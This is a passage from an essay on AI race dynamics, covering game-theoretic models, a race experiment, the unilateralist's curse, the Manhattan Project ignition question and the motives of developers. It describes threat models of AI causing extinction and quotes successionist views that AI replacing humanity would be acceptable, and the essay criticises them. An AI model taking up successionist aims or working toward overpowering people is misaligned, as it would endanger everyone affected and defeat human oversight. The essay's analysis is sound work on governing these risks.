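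Mutual acceleration is also still an equilibrium. If the rival accelerates, this country does better by accelerating too, getting 30 instead of 10. It suffers the shared loss either way, so the loss cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues therefore agree with Tan that a country should accelerate if its rival does, but they disagree about whether the rival has to accelerate.

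Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, when both sides can still hold back and nobody suffers a catastrophe if they do. Tan describes the moment of deployment in a race already under way, when each side assumes the other will accelerate. The models also differ in what the loser gets. In Tan's simplest case, the country that comes second gets nothing, but in the RAND model it can do fairly well by adopting the winner's technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins and the player stays safe. The more likely a safe loss is, the less reason a country has to move first.

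Which model fits better depends on whether developers can still change each other's plans. I doubt there is one moment when this stops being possible. Even a company with a finished system could wait a month if it were certain its rivals would too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, works out how large the risk must be for mutual restraint to hold. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, it wins unless the system kills everyone. Breaking an agreement therefore stops paying when the risk is above

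*W* / (*W* + *D*)

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Above that level the race becomes a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust the other to help.

In this formula, caring about others greatly lowers the risk at which a developer would keep an agreement. A selfish developer who would gain $1 billion and values their own life at $10 million would keep one only if the risk were above 99%, because to them doom is only a hundredth as bad as winning is good. For a developer with a weight on others of one in 10,000, the threshold is about one in 8,000. Two such developers could both hold back from a 1% risk without anyone forcing them to, which two selfish ones could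 not.

They would also need some trust in each other, though perhaps not much. The post assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. If the risk of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. If doom is 90 times as bad, about 4% is enough. A commenter objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, since someone in charge of building superintelligence might otherwise die of old age. The risk of doom would then have to reach 50% to justify holding back, and few developers think it is that high.

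In a second version of the RAND model, countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate from then on, and the fear of this can keep both of them careful. But the threat deters them only if many more rounds are likely. As AGI gets closer, they have less future cooperation to lose, so an agreement could break down when the danger is greatest.

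Secrecy also weakens the threat that rivals will react to cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms that have agreed on a slower pace can see only what their rivals have deployed. The longer a firm can keep a new system to itself, the bigger the lead it can build before they react, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, is less hopeful about repetition. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both sides sabotage each other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first all make the conflict worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential risks that build up over time. In both studies, though, the prospect of a shared disaster can make restraint worthwhile.

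### What people did in a small race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played companies racing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

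The player who got furthest won a prize of 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback if they won.

Even in the harshest group, a little risk could greatly raise a player's expected payoff. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize but face a 10% chance of losing it, for an expected payoff of about 99.

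Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe about equally often in both groups, and those who liked gambling in a separate task were no more likely to choose it.

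The researchers added the 10% group later. In a simple comparison, it differed significantly from the other two groups. Most of the results suggest more Unsafe play at the lower risk, although one caption has the opposite. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that covered the second round onwards and controlled for other factors.

The researchers then looked for other patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, this effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Players who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

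The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind makes people reckless, though that may well be true.

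The copying does fit the models, because people who hold back only as long as their rival does are behaving like players in a stag hunt. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10%, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy.

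However, an Unsafe choice in this experiment could cause a setback only for the player who made it, and players who lost the race faced no setback. Extinction is nearly the reverse, because most of the loss falls on other people and losing the race protects nobody. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether considerate people hold back when strangers are in danger. It may understate their caution, since they had little reason to play Safe for anyone else's sake.

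### What makes it easier to hold back

Developers who would rather be careful face what economists call a *collective action problem*: each would accept the cost of caution if the others did, but nobody wants to pay it alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, believe that many AI companies are in this position. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so they may have been inclined to think well of such companies. They list five conditions that make it easier for rivals to cooperate:

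- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that cheats while others cooperate doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last condition isn't enough by itself. In the RAND numbers, raising the shared loss from 10 to 30 makes mutual restraint stable, but a country that holds back alone then gets 10 instead of 30. Even extinction, the largest possible shared loss, won't hold rivals back if each is convinced that the others will go ahead.

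Developers may gain less from cheating than people assume. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company into a market doesn't always do best. Later entrants can learn from its research, see what customers want, and wait until the regulations are clear. Some business researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. AI development may also have no fixed end, in which case a company that falls behind this year can catch up later. If so, the prize in all these models is too large, and careful developers have less to fear from coming second. A system that quickly improved itself could still give its owner a lasting lead, but Askell and colleagues considered that speculative in 2019.

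Developers can work directly on building trust. OpenAI suggested that companies could be open about how much they spend on safety, publicly commit to a high standard, and work together on ways to measure it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly drop it.

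Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they say they don't find that assumption plausible. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A developer who assumes that every rival is selfish will see no point in holding back, and rivals who see that developer race ahead will conclude that it is selfish too.

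## How well-meaning developers can cause a catastrophe by misjudging it

Suppose every developer valued strangers' lives as highly as their own and didn't mind which developer succeeded. They would have no reason to race, but one of them could still mistakenly judge a technology safe and release it, killing everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this danger grows with the number of developers who could release the technology, even if each one judges it just as carefully.

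"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people working on defences, but it might also help people who want a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Like his colleagues, he wants what is best for everyone, but he is the most optimistic about publication, and his view alone determines the outcome.

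The *unilateralist's curse* arises when any one of several people can take a step alone. The most optimistic person then determines whether it happens, so it happens too often. Auctions have a similar problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the winner may have paid too much, at least in the other bidders' judgment.

### One optimist among ten

In the model, each developer estimates how good a release would be for the world and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is equally likely to make it too high or too low. Values are measured in standard deviations of the error, each roughly the size of a typical mistake. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the release's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single developer wrongly favours it about 16%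 of the time.

That developer gets it right 84.1% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* developers gets it wrong is therefore

1 − 0.841^*N*

The chance that at least one developer goes ahead with the release is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. The table shows this chance for releases with different levels of harm.

| Harm, in standard deviations | One developer | Five | Ten | Twenty |
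|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The lower rows are less reassuring than they look. Few people misjudge a release that is obviously terrible, but judgements of extinction risk vary enormously. A 1% chance of killing everyone is a huge expected loss, yet developers could easily mistake it for no chance at all, which would put a disastrous release in one of the upper rows.

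The figures also assume that errors are independent, so one developer's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. But developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests, so they probably share some errors. If they all made identical errors, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% with ten developers, the same as with one. If half of the variation in their errors came from a shared source, the chance would be about 54%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement among developers poor evidence that something is safe.

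Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from 1939. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about the idea, which in this account started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) instead traces the British project to a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. If that is right, Rotblat's silence might have made little difference, because several people could have started the project.

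### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who can act alone should become less willing to do so, enough that the group doesn't act too often. They could pool their evidence, vote, or let one person decide for everyone. That person could be the tallest, as long as tall people aren't unusually optimistic.

The next table applies the same model to five developers with independent errors. The release is either harmful or beneficial by one standard deviation.

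| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen developer decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Developers who lose a vote don't have to change their minds. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought."

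Developers who can't communicate can also correct for the curse. A developer's decision to release a technology matters only if nobody else releases it, and in that case the others have presumably judged it too harmful. Each developer therefore has a reason to doubt their own estimate. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, four developers do best if each releases the technology only when they think its benefit is at least one standard deviation. The chance that they release a technology whose harm is one standard deviation then falls from 50% to 9%, while one with a benefit of the same size still has a 94% chance of release. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse doesn't apply to all agents as such.

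Deciding who gets a vote is harder. People who concluded early that a technology was too dangerous mostly didn't learn to build it, so a vote among those who can release it leaves out many pessimists. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and suggest there may be moral grounds for giving a vote to everyone affected, but they leave the question open.

Scientists have sometimes deferred to one another. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

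### When the lone dissenter is right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and deferred to it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since progress has often come from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission.

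They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that a little extra rashness helped them. Ellsberg might also have won the imagined vote if it had included the public.

Another reply, specific to extinction, is that the historical record can't include a maverick who ended the human species, because nobody would be here to count the case. Ellsberg also gave other people information they could use to make up their own minds, whereas a developer who defies everyone else to launch a dangerous system takes that choice away from them.

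Vetoes have the opposite fault, as the bottom row of the table shows. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, one government can block a good safety agreement by misjudging it. Governments can also misuse vetoes to protect their own interests. Bostrom and colleagues note that UN Security Council members often justify their vetoes by appealing to the common good, though some of these vetoes presumably reflect national interests. People can reconsider a wrongly blocked release, so it does less permanent damage than extinction. But if the technology would have saved lives, some people will die while it is blocked.

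### Wanting to believe it is safe

In the model, developers are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Someone who stands to gain from a release probably errs more often toward optimism. *Motivated belief* is a belief that a person holds partly because it suits them. It lets selfishness affect a decision even when the person sincerely wants to do what is best for everyone.

Salary, status and hope can all lead developers to underestimate risk. Engineers who decide that their product might kill everyone must either give up well-paid work or live with knowing that they are still building it. A researcher with twenty years in the field who reaches the same conclusion must also accept that the work that made their name may have been a mistake. A developer who hopes the technology will cure a parent's illness has a kinder motive, but it also biases them towards a low estimate of the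 risk.

A team can mislead itself this way without anyone lying. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. A team that accepts the first result will be fooled 20% of the time. Another team accepts any pass, but assumes the test was faulty when the system fails, and reruns it up to twice. If the results are independent, that team will be fooled 49% of the time.

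Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested self-serving judgement in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs played the two sides in a lawsuit for up to $100,000 in damages over a road accident. Both sides read the same file and guessed what a judge had awarded, and accurate guesses earned a small bonus. Among pairs who knew their sides before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle.

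The bias appeared even though the participants had held their roles only briefly and had a reason to guess accurately. Developers hold theirs for years and have far more at stake. But the participants were preparing to argue a case, and their lives didn't depend on guessing well. The experiment makes it plausible that a personal stake distorts sincere judgement, but it doesn't show how much a salary changes anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

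The distortion might have to be large. The charity donor in the earlier example, who gives others a weight of one in 2,000, would accept an added risk of at most about one in 40,000 for a gain of $1 billion. If the true risk were 1%, they would launch only if they underestimated it by a factor of about 400. But some experts, such as Andrew Ng, have dismissed the whole worry, so a developer who wants to believe the risk is much lower can find support for that view.

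Some insiders resist this pressure, at least partly. Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger both give high estimates of the risk, although their employers are building the technology. Motivated belief could still affect such people in other ways, for example by making their own laboratory seem safer to them than its rivals.

Even a moderate shared bias weakens the protection a vote provides. If all five developers overrate a release by half a standard deviation, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%, and the chance that a majority wrongly approves it rises from 3% to 17%. With a bias of one standard deviation, the chance of wrong approval by a majority rises to 50%.

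### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to judge whether their own work might cause human extinction. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, worked on the problem. He recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan that he had found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely" (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, 2023).

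The physicists needed to know whether hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it by radiation. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified report. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the "safety factor" (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The reaction could sustain itself only if this factor fell below 1.

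The report deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen fuses. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan reprints. It got that low only at tens of billions of degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees, much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star.

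But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists couldn't strictly rule out ignition before the test. In the early 1950s, scientists measured this with a specially built accelerator at Oak Ridge and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report assumed. Teller also asked another group to redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

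The evidence is much weaker for the story that Compton would tolerate a risk of up to three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

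Buck was recounting, fourteen years after the test, a conversation with Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton's own memoir says that he and Oppenheimer wanted further experiments, and their summary doesn't mention any odds. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Buck's figure. Few people knew about the physicists' fears before Buck's article, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

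The calculation gives another reason to doubt the story, because it compares energy gained with energy lost, and a safety factor of 1.6 isn't a probability. As Polborn pointed out, the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had made a mistake. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a serious error, and a one in 1,000 chance of ignition if they had made one. Even if the calculation put the risk at zero, the total risk would then be one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

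Ord doubts that the physicists managed this risk well enough. He points to the 1954 hydrogen bomb test, whose yield was three times what physicists expected because they were wrong about lithium-7. The comparison is fair but limited, because a threefold error could have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6 but not a temperature gap of more than ten-thousandfold. Bethe's confidence seems reasonable, though it depended on theory that nobody had tested with nitrogen.

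In another story, Enrico Fermi put the chance of ignition at about 10%, but it would be unwise to treat this as a real estimate. Fermi spoke of the chance of "a miracle", and Bethe remembered him taking bets on the end of the world to relieve the tension. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a post about Ellsberg's later book *The Doomsday Machine* on the blog "Our future, our universe, and other weighty topics", repeats the story.

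Ord thinks the physicists were vulnerable to motivated thinking, because the bomb would greatly benefit their country. But they also had good reason to want the truth, since a mistake would have killed them and their families. Their memories may be less reliable than their calculations. Bethe told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense", but Wellerstein suspects that he was tired of the subject by then and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

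Very few people had any say in the decision. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and Ord says it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide for everyone that the checks were good enough. "Our future, our universe, and other weighty topics" says there is no record that the scientists told an American president about the risk, although a missing record is weak evidence that they didn't. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the dangers to life on Earth.

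Hitler, by contrast, did hear about a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise that a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Inside Science says that Germany had mostly given up on the bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, so Hitler's reaction doesn't mean that caution ended the project.

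### Which marks of considerateness help

Taking everyone's interests into account, the most basic mark of a considerate developer, does little to prevent a catastrophe caused by misjudgment. All the developers in the model already do this, and one of them still releases something harmful. Being willing to stop at great personal sacrifice doesn't help much either, because developers act on that willingness only when they believe the risk is too high.

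Spending time and money on measuring the risk helps more. Suppose a release's harm equals one standard deviation of the developers' errors in judging it. If better tests halve those errors, the harm equals two standard deviations, and the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead falls from 58% to 11%. But developers who want good news may keep testing until they get it. Other people can catch this if they see the failed tests as well as the passes. Outsiders could not check the 1946 report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because it stayed classified until the 1970s.

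Seeking consent brings in people who never chose to build the technology, which makes up for the shortage of pessimists among developers. It is less useful for finding technical errors, since few voters could check a calculation about nitrogen. Even experts from neighbouring fields can raise false alarms. In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear of igniting the air and cited Buck's figure of three in a million. Weapons scientists had to explain again why it couldn't happen.

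The best protection is to accept the judgement of outsiders who understand the work, gain nothing from the release and have the power to stop it. They should decide as a group, because giving each of them a veto would block too many beneficial releases. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project, without giving up secrecy, could have had a "red team" make the strongest case against going ahead and a separate group of physicists work through the ignition problem independently. But if those reviewers had also been working on the bomb, they would have had some of the same reasons to want a reassuring answer.

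## Whether motive or capability matters more

Outside reviewers can catch developers' mistakes only while there are few enough developers to review. If anyone could build a dangerous technology at home, one person who wanted a catastrophe might be enough to cause it. How much motives matter therefore depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe. It also depends on whether anyone knows how to make a powerful technology safe, because good intentions achieve little without that skill.

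### The power to destroy

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

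Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have the weapons. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

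Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing terrible acts, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, so a vulnerable world needn't be at risk of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

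Bostrom's examples differ in who does the damage, and so in how much better motives would help.

| Example | Who does the damage | Would better motives help? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people who want mass destruction, among the many able to cause it | Very little, unless almost nobody still wanted it |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful states, each with a strong reason to attack first | A lot, even if only some of them became more peaceful |
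| Worse global warming | Billions of people who each gain from doing slight harm | Only if people became much harder to tempt |
| Surprising strangelets | Physicists whose experiment destroys the planet through honest error | No, because they already mean well |

In the "safe first strike" example, missile submarines are easy to track, so whichever side attacks first destroys the other's weapons and survives. Two ordinary governments might then start a nuclear war out of mutual fear. The same technology would be much less alarming if the two countries were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

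In his "worse global warming" scenario, Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person some fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough to refuse any saving below 2%, they would avert the disaster only if the saving were between 1% and 2%.

Each participant in this example causes a large amount of harm. If the disaster killed 15% of humanity, four billion participants would each be responsible for 0.3 deaths on average. With lives valued at $1 million, that is $300,000 of harm to save perhaps a few hundred dollars. Someone who gave strangers even a hundredth of the weight they gave themselves would refuse, if they thought of it that way. But each person can tell themselves that their choice won't affect whether the disaster happens, like Grace's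 customer choosing between a human lawyer and an AI one.

### How access changes which motives matter

The formula behind the unilateralist's curse works for motives as well as for mistakes. If *n* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a chance *f* of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of people with the motive | 10 able people | 1,000 | 1 million |
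|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

If one person in a million wants to cause mass death, a group of ten people who are able to do so has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including someone who wants to. In a group of a million, the chance is 63%. A motive that half of all people share, such as a willingness to take a small risk for a large personal gain, is almost certain to be present in a group of ten. So ordinary motives are the main worry when few people have access to a dangerous technology, and rare motives become important as access spreads.

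Improving people's motives also does less good as access spreads. If half of those who want mass death stopped wanting it, the chance would fall from 63% to 39% with a million people who have access, but only from almost 100% to 99.3% with ten million. Bostrom guesses that halving the number who want mass death would reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation; it could be one or many thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents the disaster only if the full number would have been enough and half is not.

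The formula treats people with the capability as a random sample, but often they aren't. A new biological technology might at first require specialists in a certain kind of laboratory, so screening applicants could keep dangerous people away from it for a few years. But some groups may attract dangerous people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

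Today's leading AI companies are more like a few powerful states than a crowd of people with home-made bombs. Bostrom treats a gamble with extinction like a tempting first strike. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed another ten years to settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted humanity to wait, but even without any unusual motive, they might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler wouldn't. As long as only a handful of companies can build the most dangerous systems, people who want to kill everyone are a smaller worry than people who want to win or get rich. That would change if someone stole such a system, or if it became cheap to build.

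### Motives other than self-interest

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) defines *malevolence* by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others to further one's own interests), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism. Many people have mild forms of these traits, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with people like Hitler, Mao and Stalin, who had some of them to an extreme degree. Sadists want others to suffer. The other three traits are more like extreme selfishness, because they mostly make people more willing to hurt others to get something else they want.

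Malevolent people may be more common among business, military and political leaders than in the general population, because they crave power and some of their traits help them get it. If one leader in a hundred were malevolent, a group of ten leaders would have about a 10% chance of including one. A malevolent person in charge of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence for a link between malevolent leaders and extinction risk is fairly weak. People may also notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Screening for malevolence is difficult because a clever person can lie on a questionnaire.

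Fanatics may care nothing for their own comfort or survival. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes them as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. By its count, fanatics were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities, alongside other causes such as economic instability. Of the other two, it attributes the First World War mainly to competition between states and King Leopold's rule of the Congo mainly to greed.

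The wish to do extreme harm to some people may be much more common than one in a million. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which 11% to 14% of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave answers in favour of creating a hell, if none existed, where evil people would suffer forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. Few of these people would act on this view, and it isn't a wish for extinction, because the punishment requires living victims.

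A person can also accept extinction without hating anyone. On the *successionist* view, AI should take over from humanity as children take over from their parents. Elon Musk testified in April 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life-forms (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, and it suited his explanation of why he helped to found OpenAI.

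Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, has made the case in public. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or to technologically enhanced humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. Humanity has no single authority or agreed view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
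3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people should be proud of this succession, though he accepts that it could go badly and says that change should be voluntary. He was blunter in a 2015 talk quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, where he supposed that AI kills everyone and asked whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. Even if all four of his steps are right, they show only that succession will come eventually, which is no reason to hurry it or to accept extinction as part of it. And if change has to be voluntary, developers may not impose succession on people who don't want it.

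Patel replied that thinking of AI systems as humanity's offspring wouldn't be enough to make people comfortable giving them power. The Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about leaving them in charge. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said that Page's and Sutton's arguments gave him the creeps. He wants governments to criminalize work towards AI that could overpower people and has its own self-interest by design, as they have with human cloning.

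A selfish wish to live would restrain some of these people much more than others.

| Motive | Would fear of death restrain them? | Would extinction defeat their aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Yes, though less than would be best for humanity | Yes |
| Malevolence | Usually, since they want to live and rule | Usually, since nobody would be left to rule or hurt |
| Fanaticism | Often not | Usually, since the cause would lose its followers |
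| Successionism | Yes, if they want to live themselves | No, if AI survives |
| Wish for mass death | No | No |

Most malevolent people and fanatics want a world with people in it, so they would see extinction as a failure. They are more likely to cause it by taking reckless risks or starting a war than by seeking it. Successionists can be kind, patient and honest and still see no great loss in the end of humanity.

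### The skill to make it safe

Some people who expect extinction from AI think developers' motives hardly matter. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to give it the preferences they intend. The Chernobyl reactor exploded even though its operators had a well-understood machine and careful safety manuals, which they neglected. AI engineers have no comparable understanding or manual. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to the institute's *The Problem*.

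A related argument is that developers have nothing to gain from being selfish. The head of a laboratory dies like everyone else if alignment fails. If it succeeds, everyone may be so well off that owning the company no longer matters. On this view, the people building superintelligence are confused rather than greedy or wicked, and the way to stop them is to explain their mistake.

This argument, like the one from fear of death, would be decisive only if disaster were nearly certain. When disaster is only a risk, selfish people will accept a greater chance of it than considerate people would, especially if they expect to be rich or famous for some years before anything goes wrong.

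Motives also affect how long developers keep working on safety. In the earlier example where the risk fell over 70 years, a selfish 55-year-old would wait five years before launching, while the best wait for humanity was sixty. If a selfish developer will wait five years and a considerate one sixty, and a launch is disastrous unless the safety work is finished first, then motives decide the outcome when the work takes between five and sixty years, because only the considerate developer finishes it. Both would finish work that takes three years, and neither would finish work that takes a hundred. The argument that motives don't matter therefore holds only if alignment is very easy or extremely hard, and nobody has shown that it is either.

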